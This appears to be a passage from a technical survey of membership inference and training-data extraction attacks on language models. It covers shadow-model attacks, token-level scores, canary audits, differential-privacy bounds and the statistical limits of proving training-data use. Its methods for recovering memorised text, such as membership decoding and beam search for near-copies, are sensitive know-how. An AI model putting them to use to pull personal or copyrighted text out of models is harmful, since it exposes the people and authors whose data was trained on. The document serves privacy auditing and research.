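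The two research groups got different results on GPT-2. Chen and colleagues found that neither their attack nor the ratio of average losses did better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.505, and they attribute this to the model's small size. In the EZ-MIA experiments, even the plain loss attack had AUCs above 0.72. Both groups fine-tuned for three epochs on 10,000 texts, so size alone cannot be the reason. Chen and colleagues' texts were at least four times as long, which may have left GPT-2 with less capacity for each one.

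### A classifier trained on other people's models

Researchers based the rules described so far on their own ideas about where memorisation shows. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, train a neural network to learn the rule instead. Anyone who fine-tunes a model knows which texts went into it, so each run produces labelled examples of members and non-members for training the network.

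The researchers fine-tuned ten language models on each of three text collections. For each token of a text, they recorded 154 numbers, including the token's loss under the fine-tuned and base models, the difference between the two losses, the correct token's rank in each model's predictions, and the scores of each model's most and least likely tokens. They then trained a classifier with under 500,000 parameters to predict membership from the sequence of these numbers.

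This differs from ordinary shadow modelling because none of the 30 models imitates the target. The tester trains the classifier once and applies it to other people's fine-tuned models, provided the base model is available and the tester can see both models' scores for the whole vocabulary. The whole project took about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly the number needed to pre-train four of Hayes and colleagues' 140-million-parameter models.

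Variety in the training data mattered more than the amount. With 18,000 training examples in each case, a classifier trained on a single combination of model and dataset had an AUC of 0.998 on new texts from that combination but 0.796 on other models and datasets. A classifier trained on 600 examples from each of 30 combinations had an AUC of 0.860 on those other models and datasets.

The classifier's average AUC was 0.908 on seven transformers and four datasets it had never seen, compared with 0.887 for EZ-MIA and 0.760 for comparing average losses with the base model's. At an FPR of 1%, its TPR was 37.5% and EZ-MIA's was 23.0%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPRs were 17.1% and 6.1%, but these are less certain because the test set, 5% of the texts, had only about 500 non-members for each combination of model and dataset, so this rate allows less than one false positive.

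In a separate comparison, averaging each feature over the text instead of keeping the token sequence lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.925 to 0.875. Part of the token-level gain therefore comes from weighting tokens differently, even with 154 measurements at each position.

The classifier was trained only on transformers, but it also worked on three models with other architectures, with an AUC of 0.963 on Mamba, 0.972 on RWKV and 0.936 on RecurrentGemma. Ilić and colleagues conclude that memorisation leaves the same signature whatever a model's architecture.

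The classifier does transfer to the non-transformers, but its higher scores there do not show that it works better on them. The plain loss attack also scored higher on Mamba (0.867) than on the transformers (0.622), so Mamba had probably memorised more. The researchers fully tuned the three non-transformers but used LoRA for several of the transformers. Comparing only fully tuned models of similar size narrowed the gap in AUC from 4.9 to 4.3 points, which leaves most of it unexplained.

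The attack does worse on text that the base model has already learned, because its comparison measures what fine-tuning changed. Its AUC on Wikipedia passages was 0.781 for Llama-2 7B, probably because Llama-2 had trained on Wikipedia before fine-tuning. None of these papers tested the per-token likelihood-ratio attack on the same targets, so it is unclear how much a full set of shadow models would add.

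A learned classifier also works on diffusion language models. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, a classifier that used a text's loss with four different proportions of its tokens hidden, along with other signals, had an average AUC of 0.878 on fine-tuned models with 0.6 billion parameters. Removing these losses from the classifier's inputs lowered the AUC by 0.130.

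### Which tokens the model remembers

A score for each token can also show where in a text the leakage is. Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, developed InfoRMIA for this purpose. It modifies RMIA, which counts how many other texts have a lower ratio than the one under test. InfoRMIA averages the logarithms of the comparisons instead of counting them:

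$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{p(x \mid \theta)}{p(x)} + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid \theta)\big)$$

The first term is the logarithm of RMIA's ratio for $x$, and $z$ stands for the alternatives to $x$. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the target's probabilities for the alternatives differ from the shadow models'.

When $x$ is a whole text, the second term is the same for every text tested against one model, so InfoRMIA ranks texts by the first term alone. Its advantage over RMIA is then that it produces no ties. When $x$ is a single token, the alternatives are the other tokens in the vocabulary, so the tester no longer needs a separate collection of texts for comparison. The second term then changes from position to position.

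Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens. Before the next token, the shadow models give the correct token a probability of 0.2 and the others 0.5 and 0.3. The target gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first term is log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69. The second, calculated over all three tokens, is

$$0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.2} = 0.09$$

so the token scores 0.79. The second term works as a correction. If the next token were drawn at random from the shadow models' own predictions, the first term would average −0.09, and adding 0.09 brings the average score to exactly zero. A token therefore scores well only if the target predicts it better than a general change in predictions at that position would explain.

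Tao and Shokri fine-tuned GPT-2 on random halves of AG News and of ai4privacy, a collection of synthetic documents with the personal details marked, so members and non-members came from the same distribution. They attacked each target model with a single shadow model fine-tuned in the same way. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Dataset | Epochs | LiRA | InfoRMIA, whole text | InfoRMIA, averaged over tokens |
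|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 1 | 3.6% | 23.0% | 20.2% |
| AG News | 4 | 9.0% | 16.2% | 20.6% |
| ai4privacy | 1 | 3.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ai4privacy | 4 | 10.4% | 27.2% | 23.2% |

Scoring tokens separately did worse than scoring the whole text in three of the four cases. A simple average of the token scores weights a name and a comma equally, so it loses the advantage that the window vote and EZ-MIA gain by treating tokens differently. The large gap between LiRA and InfoRMIA is partly due to the setup. With one shadow model and one variance for all texts, offline LiRA on the average loss should rank texts almost exactly as the whole-text version of InfoRMIA does, so the LiRA in this comparison probably used a different score or variance.

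The token scores are more useful for an auditor who wants to see what a model has retained. On AG News, names of people had the highest average score of any type of word. The first version of *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* reports an average of 0.156 for these names and 0.095 for words that named nothing in particular. Names were also about two and a half times as likely to be among the 1% of tokens with the highest scores.

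On ai4privacy, however, the marked personal details scored slightly lower on average than the other tokens, and two of the ten highest-scoring texts contained no personal details. A text's overall score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model has memorised the sensitive part. The shadow models had trained on the same kind of text, so general learning about the domain should affect these scores less than it affects a comparison with a base model.

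### Pre-trained models

A pre-trained model has no base model to compare with, so Chang and colleagues use only the target's own losses. Their attack, CAMIA (context-aware membership inference attack), assumes that a model relies on memory mainly when the preceding words leave the next one uncertain. If a text was in the training data, the model should become confident sooner.

CAMIA combines several signals from the per-token loss vector. One is the slope of a line fitted to the losses, which is −1.2 per token for the four losses of "Membership inference attack" (4.61, 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22). Others include the average loss over only the first part of the text, the share of tokens with a low loss, how irregularly the loss rises and falls, and an average loss adjusted for repeated tokens. The attack also gives the model the text twice, since repetition should lower the loss less if the model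 has already memorized the text.

For each signal, the tester calculates the share of known non-members whose value is at least as suggestive of membership as the text's. If 2% of non-members have a slope at least as steep as the text's, the text gets 0.02 for slope. The tester adds up these shares, and a low total suggests membership. This requires some known non-members, but no model other than the one being tested.

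On arXiv papers, CAMIA reached a TPR of 32.00% at an FPR of 1%, up from the best earlier result of 20.11%. The target was a version of Pythia 2.8B trained on the Pile with duplicates removed. The test used the strictest of three filters, which keeps only non-members that share few short runs of words with the training data. The next table gives results under milder filters, using a slightly weaker way of combining the signals.

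| Non-members kept | CAMIA | Plain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% of 7-token runs in the training data | 23.91% | 14.94% |
| Under 20% of 13-token runs in the training data | 4.00% | 2.74% |
| Under 80% of 13-token runs in the training data | 0.41% | 0.50% |

Under the mildest filter, which leaves the non-members closest to a random sample, CAMIA does worse than guessing. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop to overlapping texts being harder to tell apart. But the filter also changes the kind of text in the non-member set, as it did in Duan and colleagues' tests, and the attack may be detecting that difference.

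The size of the loss gap supports the second explanation. On arXiv papers under the strict filter, members and non-members differed in average loss by 0.36 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. In Banaei and colleagues' controlled experiment on OLMo 2, training on a document once lowered its loss by 0.022 per token, about a sixteenth as much. The gap also changed little with model size, rising from 0.31 at 160 million parameters to 0.38 at 12 billion. A difference in difficulty between the two sets of papers would produce this pattern, whereas memorisation should increase considerably with model size.

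Chang and colleagues checked whether members and non-members differed in the text itself. A classifier given only the words caught 0% of arXiv members at an FPR of 1%, but 32% on GitHub code and 66% on mathematics problems. The arXiv result does not rule out a difference in the text, because a simple classifier can separate two groups on average and still make too many mistakes among its most confident guesses to catch any members at that FPR. The same classifier also caught 0% on biomedical papers, where Meeus and colleagues' word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.78 on a strictly filtered set.

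Tao and Shokri ran the token-level version of InfoRMIA on Pythia models with the mildest filter. At an FPR of 1%, it identified 21.2% of the members in GitHub code on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. On the other six kinds of text, its average TPR was 0.8%, slightly below the 1% expected from guessing. The plain loss attack did about as well on GitHub, at 21.9%, and the member and non-member GitHub files can be told apart without a model.

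Their comparison model was a small Pythia checkpoint saved after the first of 143,000 training steps. Later checkpoints worked less well, the researchers argue, because they had already trained on more of the members. But after one step a model has learned almost nothing, so it probably gives nearly the same probability to every token. Comparing the target's loss with this model's loss then subtracts little more than a constant, so the attack depends almost entirely on the target's own predictions.

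## What the attack tells a developer about memorisation

Unlike an outside tester, a developer auditing its own model knows what it trained on, can withhold texts at random so that members and non-members are the same kind of text, and can train shadow models with its own recipe or insert canaries. Under these conditions, a successful attack shows that the model behaves differently on a text because it was trained on that text, but not that anyone could recover the text from the model.

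### Detection without recovery

The usual extraction test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training text and checks whether it continues with the next 50. The probability of that continuation is the product of 50 token probabilities, so it depends on the absolute loss, whereas LiRA depends only on how the loss compares with that of other models.

Text A from the LiRA example had an average loss of 2.8 under models trained on it and 3.0 under the others. At those losses, a 50-token continuation would have a probability of $e^{-140}$, or about $10^{-61}$, under an IN model and $e^{-150}$, or about $10^{-65}$, under an OUT model. Training made the continuation 22,000 times as probable, but it is still so improbable that the model would never produce it in practice.

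Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, count a continuation as extractable if its probability is at least 0.001. Over 50 tokens, that requires an average loss of at most 0.14 per token, or a typical token probability of at least 0.87.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether the texts their attack detected could also be extracted from their 140-million-parameter model, which was trained for one pass over the recommended amount of text. They took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores and calculated the probability of the second 50 tokens given the first 50. Of these texts, 713 were members, whereas a random choice would include about 500. The most recoverable continuation had a probability of about 0.0067, so the model would produce it about once in 150 attempts. Most of the others, members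 and non-members alike, had probabilities of around $10^{-44}$ or less.

The model was small and had seen each text about once, so it had probably memorised very little that any method could extract. The experiment therefore shows that detection is possible without extraction, but it is much weaker evidence about how closely detection and extraction are related in a model that memorises a lot.

### Continuations that are almost exact

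Hayes and colleagues measured the probability of the exact continuation, which can miss text that a model reproduces with a small change. A companion article, *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B's highest-ranked continuation of one passage matches the novel except that it ends in an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so an exact-match test would count it as a failure.

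Counting near-copies is difficult because there are so many of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion 50-token sequences differ from a given one in at most two places. A tester could sample continuations at random and count the near-copies among them, but estimating a probability of 0.001 reliably would take about 100,000 samples per text.

Cooper and colleagues instead use a form of beam search. At each step, the search keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens. It ends with up to 800 complete continuations and their exact probabilities. The researchers sum the probabilities of those within five token edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) of the true text. The total is a lower bound on the probability of generating a near-copy, because the search may have dropped others. The method takes about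 as much computation as drawing 20 random samples. For the passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text had a probability of 0.14, and the near-copies together had a probability of at least 0.72.

The table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data that OLMo 2 32B reproduced, by four definitions.

| Test | Exact match | Within five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most probable next token | 0.61% | 1.62% |
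| Probability of at least 0.001 when sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test, in the top left corner, finds less than a quarter of the passages that the broadest test finds. The rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles written after the training cutoff, so the broader tests are not simply counting predictable text as memorised.

The undercount grows with model size. On *The Great Gatsby*, counting near-copies added 76 extractable passages for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the 40 that the sampling rule allowed. On average, the 1,606 passages were well above the threshold for extraction, with their near-copies having a total probability of 0.086. The highest total was 0.863. The near-copies typically differed from the exact text in spacing,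 punctuation or spelling.

Hayes and colleagues' model probably would not generate near-copies of the text either. A probability of $10^{-44}$ means a total loss of about 100 over the 50 tokens. For a version with five substitutions to reach a probability of 0.001, the other 45 tokens could have a total loss of only about 7, so each of the five replaced tokens would need a probability of roughly one in a hundred million. A text that the model predicts moderately badly throughout does not have its loss concentrated in five tokens.

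### Using membership signals to recover text

Membership signals can also help a tester extract text that a model has almost memorised. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri take the last ten tokens of a training text and count how many the model fails to rank first given all the preceding text. On Pythia 6.9B, the count was zero for 10.5% of texts and one or two for about 19%.

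The researchers call every text with a count above zero partially memorised, which is too broad. A language model ranks many of the correct tokens first even in texts it has never seen, and the researchers counted only members, so there is no non-member baseline. Ten tokens is also a short passage, and some endings are easy to guess. Texts with a count of one or two are still useful for testing extraction, because always choosing the most probable token cannot recover them.

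Their method, membership decoding, changes how the tester chooses each token. It takes the target model's 20 most probable tokens and compares the target's probability $p$ for each with the probability $q$ under a much smaller model from the same family. With the researchers' default setting, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{p}{0.75\,q + 0.25}$$

Suppose the target gives a common word a probability of 0.45 and the word from the training text 0.40. The small model gives them 0.40 and 0.05. The common word then scores 0.82 and the training word 1.39, so the tester picks the training word. The constant 0.25 keeps very unlikely tokens from being picked. If the target gives a token 0.001 and the small model gives it 0.00001, the plain ratio $p/q$ is 100, but the score is only 0.004. Decoding with the plain ratio recovered almost nothing.

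On five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, membership decoding recovered between 4.9% and 9.1% of the texts with one wrongly ranked token and less than 1% of those with two. It recovered only 84% to 88% of the texts that ordinary extraction, which always chooses the most probable token, recovers every time. Multiplying the averages for Pythia 6.9B gives a total of about 9.9% of texts, compared with 10.5% for ordinary extraction. The method is therefore useful only as a supplement to ordinary extraction.

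A text that the ordinary extraction test doesn't recover may still be at risk, especially if the model ranks nearly every one of its tokens first. An attacker can recover some of those texts with only token probabilities and a small comparison model. A text with a high LiRA score and a loss of 2 per token is at much less risk of extraction.

### Canary audits

Developers can also measure memorisation by inserting canaries, but the result depends heavily on the choice of canary. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, when they fine-tuned ten models on PersonaChat, the set of conversations that Rossi and colleagues also used. Each canary was an ordinary passage followed by a "secret" of one or two tokens. The researchers drew members and non-members from the same distribution and used the plain loss-threshold attack, with no shadow models.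 The models saw each inserted canary about once on average.

The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1% on Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the first column of results, training and the attack both used the loss on the secret alone, as is common in fine-tuning. In the second, both used the loss on the whole text, as in pre-training.

| Secret | Loss on the secret | Loss on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 4.2% | 0.8% |
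| Token that is rare in the data | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| Unlikely pair of tokens | 19.2% | 10.0% |
| Token the model finds least likely | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| New token added to the vocabulary | 49.6% | 13.2% |

New tokens work well because a language model has separate weights for each token in its vocabulary. If a token appears only in canaries, only training on a canary can teach the model to predict it. The figures in the last column are lower because the loss on the passage before the secret adds noise that has little to do with the secret. The same dilution weakens attacks on ordinary text.

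New tokens were not always the best canaries. On Llama 3.2 1B, they gave a TPR of 28.2%, compared with 44.2% for random tokens. Raising that model's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 nearly doubled the TPR for new tokens, to 54.6%, and made the model slightly worse at predicting unseen text. An audit's result therefore applies to a particular training recipe and type of canary, and a developer who changes either should run the audit again.

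### From detection rates to a bound on privacy loss

A canary audit can also give a lower bound on *privacy loss*, the quantity that differential privacy limits. A training procedure is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Let the outcome be that the test accuses a particular canary. Its probability is the TPR if the canary was in the training data and the FPR if it was not, so

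$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

Ignoring δ and sampling error, a TPR of 49.6% at an FPR of 1% gives ε ≥ 3.9, while a TPR of 4.2% gives ε ≥ 1.4. But an FPR of 1% on 500 withheld canaries is only five false positives, so the true FPR could easily be 2.1%. The true TPR could also be 46%, and together these rates would lower the bound on ε from 3.9 to about 3.1.

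For models trained with differential privacy, Panda and colleagues used a stricter procedure that Steinke and colleagues introduced in 2023, which needs only one training run. The auditor creates 1,000 canaries, inserts a random half and then guesses the status of the 100 it is most confident about. Leaving δ aside, each guess can be right with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

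which is 50% when ε is 0 and 73% when ε is 1. To show with 99% confidence that ε is at least 1, the auditor needs about 84 correct guesses out of 100. Even 100 correct guesses would prove only that ε is at least 2.99, so the number of guesses limits what the audit can show, however much the model leaks.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 in four ways with a guarantee that ε was at most 4. New-token canaries gave lower bounds on ε between 0.54 and 1.01 at 99% confidence, and random-token canaries gave 0 every time. The true privacy loss is between the audit's bound and the guarantee. A bound above 4 would have revealed an error in the training code or in the mathematics behind the guarantee. A bound of 0 is no evidence of safety, since the new-token canaries found leakage under the same guarantee.

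These models were trained on each canary about 100 times. When the researchers reduced this to about once, the bound fell to 0 even with new tokens. The method is therefore little help with a differentially private model trained for one pass over its corpus.

### Why canaries do not describe ordinary text

An ordinary sentence is largely predictable from the rest of the corpus, so training on it changes a model's predictions much less than training on a random sequence does. In Rossi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the same test detected nearly all the random canaries but only about a fifth of the ordinary ones. A developer who reported the detection rate for random canaries as the model's memorisation rate would greatly exaggerate the risk to a typical text.

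The results on Qwen2.5-0.5B show that random tokens are also a poor guide to the worst case. Panda and colleagues therefore argue that developers who relied on random canaries have probably underestimated leakage. The new-token canaries come closer to the worst case, but they carry no meaning and resemble nothing in a real corpus. They show how much a training procedure *can* leak about one example, which is the quantity that differential privacy limits.

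To estimate the risk to ordinary text, a developer has to test ordinary text, withholding some of it from training at random. But the average can still hide large differences between examples. Jälkö and colleagues cite work by Aerni and colleagues (2024) in which the TPR on individual examples reached 99.9% at an FPR of 0.1%, while the average over the whole population was 4%. An auditor can find such examples by setting a separate threshold for each one, but this takes many more models than estimating the average does.

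### Precision depends on how rare members are

A developer doesn't need an attack to find out what it trained on. But it does need to know what an outsider could conclude from an accusation, and that depends on how many of the candidate texts are members. *Precision* is the share of accusations that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the candidates are members,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

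If 1% of the candidates are members, an attack with a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 1% has a precision of 0.0005/(0.0005 + 0.0099), or about 5%. If half of the candidates were members, as in most experiments, its precision would be about 83%.

An accusation multiplies the odds of membership by the TPR divided by the FPR, here 5. A differential privacy guarantee caps that multiplier at about $e^{\varepsilon}$. With ε = 1, an accusation can raise a text's chance of being a member from 1% to at most 2.7%. With ε = 4, the limit is about 36%, so accusations can still be informative under a guarantee that sounds strong.

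Jebreel and colleagues repeated the original LiRA experiment on CIFAR-10 classifiers and calculated precision using thresholds set from the shadow models. The table shows the results for an intended FPR of 0.1%.

| Training recipe | TPR | Precision, 1% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 50% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.2% | 51% | 92% | 99% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 2.8% | 22% | 73% | 95% |
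| The same, plus pretraining on another dataset | 0.6% | 5% | 37% | 84% |

The last column makes all three classifiers look dangerous, although accusations against the third would nearly always be wrong if members were rare.

Across 41 combinations of dataset, network and recipe, LiRA's TPR rose with the ratio of the model's loss on new data to its loss on training data, with a rank correlation of 0.78. A developer can calculate this ratio without training any shadow models. It is a rough guide to a model's average risk, but it cannot show which examples are most exposed.

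### Lists of vulnerable examples change between runs

A developer might want a list of the most exposed examples in order to remove or protect them. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the attack 12 times on CIFAR-10 and found that this list changed considerably between runs. They counted a picture as vulnerable if the attack flagged it in at least one of the 128 models that had trained on it, at an intended false positive rate of 0.001%. Two runs agreed on about half of the pictures that either one flagged, and all 12 runs agreed on 7.6% of the pictures that any of them flagged.

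Part of this instability could come from the lenient definition, since one unusual model is enough to put a picture on the list. Stricter definitions did little to improve agreement between runs. When a picture needed at least ten detections and no false positives, 1,435 pictures qualified in at least one run and 38 in all twelve. Changing the network or the training recipe between runs reduced agreement further.

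Ranking the pictures was more reliable. The researchers scored each picture by the gap between its typical log-ratios with and without it in the training data. The rankings from any two runs had an average correlation of 0.83. The next table shows how many top-ranked pictures stayed at the top.

| Pictures selected | In both of two runs | In all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% (50) | 26 | 6 |
| Top 1% (500) | 330 | 134 |
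| Top 10% (5,000) | 4,157 | 2,633 |

The top 1% of the ranking still changes between runs, but pictures that drop out usually stay near the top. Of those that missed the top 1% in some run, about 70% were still in the top 3%, and about 90% were in the top 6%. A developer who wants to protect the riskiest 1% of examples would therefore do better to select a wider band. Ranking also wastes less effort than a threshold. Selecting the top 2.24% in each run gave 368 pictures that appeared every time and 2,280 that appeared at least once. The threshold flagged almost the same number every time, but more than twice as many at least once.

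These results are for small images. The flip rates that Hayes and colleagues measured suggest that individual verdicts are also unstable for language models, but it is not yet clear that rankings of texts would be as stable as rankings of images.

### Comparing training recipes fairly

Developers also use membership inference to choose between training recipes, and the way they combine the scores can affect the choice. Jälkö and colleagues showed that a single threshold on the log-ratios gives each example a different FPR. Two recipes can have the same average FPR but spread their false positives differently across examples, and the comparison can then favour the wrong recipe. Jälkö and colleagues propose rescaling each example's scores so that a single threshold gives every example the same FPR, which requires no additional models if the scores are roughly Gaussian.

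A developer who draws every training set from the same pool also has to correct for the reduced variance of the scores. The correction has to cover the target models' scores as well as the fitted curves, since the targets come from the same pool and their scores also vary too little. Jälkö and colleagues move each target's score away from the mean of its group, IN or OUT, by a factor of $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the share of the variance that remains after sampling from the pool. For random halves, the factor is 1.41, so a loss 0.10 below its group's mean becomes 0.14 below. This step requires knowing whether each example was a member, so a developer can use it to evaluate an attack, but an attacker can't use it to improve one.

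## Whether an outsider can prove that a text was in the training corpus

LiRA needs much more than access to the finished model, but an author who suspects that a developer trained on a book usually has only that, as do most regulators and courts.

| What LiRA needs | What an outsider usually has |
|---|---|
| The target's architecture, size and training settings | Whatever the developer has published, which may be very little |
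| A pool of data like the target's training data | Guesses about the mixture of sources |
| Enough computing power to train dozens of models like the target | A tiny fraction of it |
| Non-members from the same distribution as the members | Later or unpublished texts, which differ in other ways |
| The probability of each token | Sometimes only the generated text |

An outsider can still run a weaker attack that uses only the target model, but then has to convince a judge that the attack rarely flags text that was not in the training corpus.

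### Why a proof needs a known false-positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can do this for a large commercial model. They treat an accusation as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the model did not train on the text. To make that hypothesis precise, they imagine a developer who has collected the text with the rest of the training data and flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false-positive rate is the chance that the test accuses a model trained after the deletion:

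$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\big[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the collected data, $x$ the text, $f$ the model, $T$ the test's score (such as the loss) and $S$ the range of scores that leads to an accusation. The probability is over repeated training runs without the text. LiRA's OUT models are a sample of such runs, so a developer can use them to estimate this probability. An outsider doesn't know $D$ or the training procedure, and could not afford the runs anyway.

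An outsider cannot reliably estimate a test's false positive rate (FPR) on the disputed text by measuring how often it wrongly flags other texts that the existing model was not trained on. Suppose that models trained without the disputed text have a loss of 0 on it half of the time and 1 otherwise, and always have a loss of 1 on other non-members. A test that flags any text with a loss below 0.5 would have a measured FPR of 0% on the other texts, but its true FPR on the disputed text would be 50%.

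Comparison texts are also a problem, because texts from after the model's cutoff date differ from older ones, as in the date-based test sets. One proposed solution is to compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff. When Meeus and colleagues did this with scientific papers for OpenLLaMA, whose cutoff was February 2023, simple classifiers could no longer tell the two groups apart. But this method can't show whether older texts were in the corpus, and the published cutoff may be inaccurate. If the developer downloaded the papers a year before that date, none of the tested papers are members, even if the model trained on many others from the same source.

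Another proposal is to test whether a model predicts a published article better than its unpublished drafts. Final versions tend to be more polished, which could make them easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues' main objection is that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained without the books would still predict "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne", because it would have trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan fiction. For the same reason, ChatGPT's ability to summarise a book is weak evidence that it trained on the book itself. Some authors have cited this ability in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

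This last objection matters most for famous works. If nobody quotes or discusses an obscure article, publishing it barely changes the rest of the training data. Its author would still need alternatives that were equally likely to be published.

### Random choices made before publication

Authors can create such alternatives themselves. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article. Later, the publisher computes the model's loss on the real number and on 9,999 other random numbers, and ranks all 10,000 from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the number, each candidate was equally likely to be the real one, whatever the model's preferences. The chance that the real number is among the ten lowest is therefore at most 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. In general, for $k$ top places and a set $\mathcal{X}$ of candidates,

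$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

Nobody has to retrain the model, because the randomness comes from the author's choice of number. The bound fails if the author did not choose at random, or if the number spread to other pages. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend meaningless canaries, such as a random string hidden in a web page's code. They also accept text watermarks, which use a secret random key to favour certain words. A model trained on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for those words, and researchers have detected this preference when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

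The remaining difficulty is getting the model to memorise the string. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) appended the same random string to many documents and trained small models on the result. Detection improved as they marked more documents, up to about 200, and as they lengthened the string. Adding more training data made detection harder, but using a larger model made up for this.

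They also tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on hashes that already occurred in its training data. A hash is a random-looking string of characters computed from a file. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, the model's loss on a hash was reliably lower than on random strings only if the hash had occurred at least 90 times. Longer hashes were much easier to detect. One 128-character hash that occurred only 12 times had a loss more than ten standard deviations below the average for random strings.

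An author with a single short story can't easily reach such numbers, and has to add the string before publication. Developers may also delete strings that look like noise. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) instead proposes invented facts written in ordinary prose, which survive data filtering better. Its test for instruction-tuned models consists of questions about those facts, so it doesn't need token probabilities. But other websites are more likely to repeat a plausible invented fact than a hidden random string, which could invalidate the bound.

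### Random strings that are already there

Hashes can also help test texts that nobody prepared in advance. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) use hashes, shortened web addresses and similar strings that occur naturally in code and discussion forums. Anyone who knows a string's format can generate any number of alternatives.

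For each real string, the researchers generated 127 others and ranked all 128 by a combination of membership scores. If the model never trained on the real strings, their ranks should be spread evenly from 1 to 128. The researchers tested whether the ranks were spread evenly, using 100 real strings from each dataset. On three Pythia models and OLMo 7B, the p-value (the chance of ranks at least this uneven if the model had not trained on the strings) was at most 0.0031 for every dataset in the training data. In the seven tests on held-out data, it was between 0.066 and 0.96, so a threshold of 0.01 gave the right answer every time.

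Seven tests are too few to confirm a false-positive rate of 1%, so the guarantee depends on generating the alternatives correctly. When the researchers deliberately used the wrong format, the test produced false accusations. Evidence that a model trained on a hash also doesn't prove that it trained on the dataset in dispute, because programmers copy hashes from one project to another. The method therefore works best with strings that appear nowhere else, and a short story or a novel may contain no such strings.

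### Guarantees that depend on comparable non-members

Other researchers replace random strings with ordinary documents that the model is known not to have trained on. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) split each document into passages, combine the evidence from them into one score, and compare that score with the scores of known non-members. A document's rank among the non-members gives its p-value. For example, a document that scores higher than all of 99 non-members has a p-value of 1 in 100. A standard correction for testing many documents then keeps the expected share of false accusations among the flagged documents below a chosen limit.

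The guarantee holds if the suspected documents, when they are not members, are *exchangeable* with the known non-members, meaning that swapping them would not change the statistics. The random number in the news article relies on the same idea, so Zhang and colleagues' argument doesn't contradict the guarantee. The disagreement is about whether an outsider can find such documents. One of the four test cases treats 105 books published by 2021 as members and 60 books published in 2023 as non-members, and word counts alone can separate groups like these. The method also needs some documents whose membership is known, which Niu and colleagues suggest getting through the developer.

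*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for a set of texts, but states that rigorous evidence about a single text is statistically unattainable.

### What one exposure reveals in OLMo 2

Banaei and colleagues measured how much evidence a well-equipped outsider could get. A coin flip decided which document of each matched pair entered the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, so they could measure the false-positive rate. They searched 8.3 tebibytes of earlier training data for overlaps of 40 words or more and replaced 156 candidate documents. This left 4,832 pairs of new documents, and the model trained once on one document from each pair.

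In 85% of pairs, the inserted document's loss fell by more than its partner's, relative to a twin model trained without the inserted documents. The effect was clear on average, but it varied so much between documents that the researchers could rarely identify a member without comparing it to its partner. At a false positive rate of 1%, more than 99 in 100 accusations would be false if 0.2% of candidates were members. Precision would be 17% if 5% of candidates were members, and 79% if half were. When the researchers required that at most 5% of accusations be false, the method flagged no documents, even when half of the candidates were members.

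Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its token-level noise raised the TPR at an FPR of 1% from 3.8% to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each source instead raised it to 16.5%, mostly because of short StackExchange forum posts, where it was 52%. For full scientific papers it was 5.5%. These figures use the twin as the comparison model. With a model that an outsider could train from the public recipe, separate thresholds gave an average TPR of 8.2%. With no comparison model, the best attack had an AUC of 0.566.

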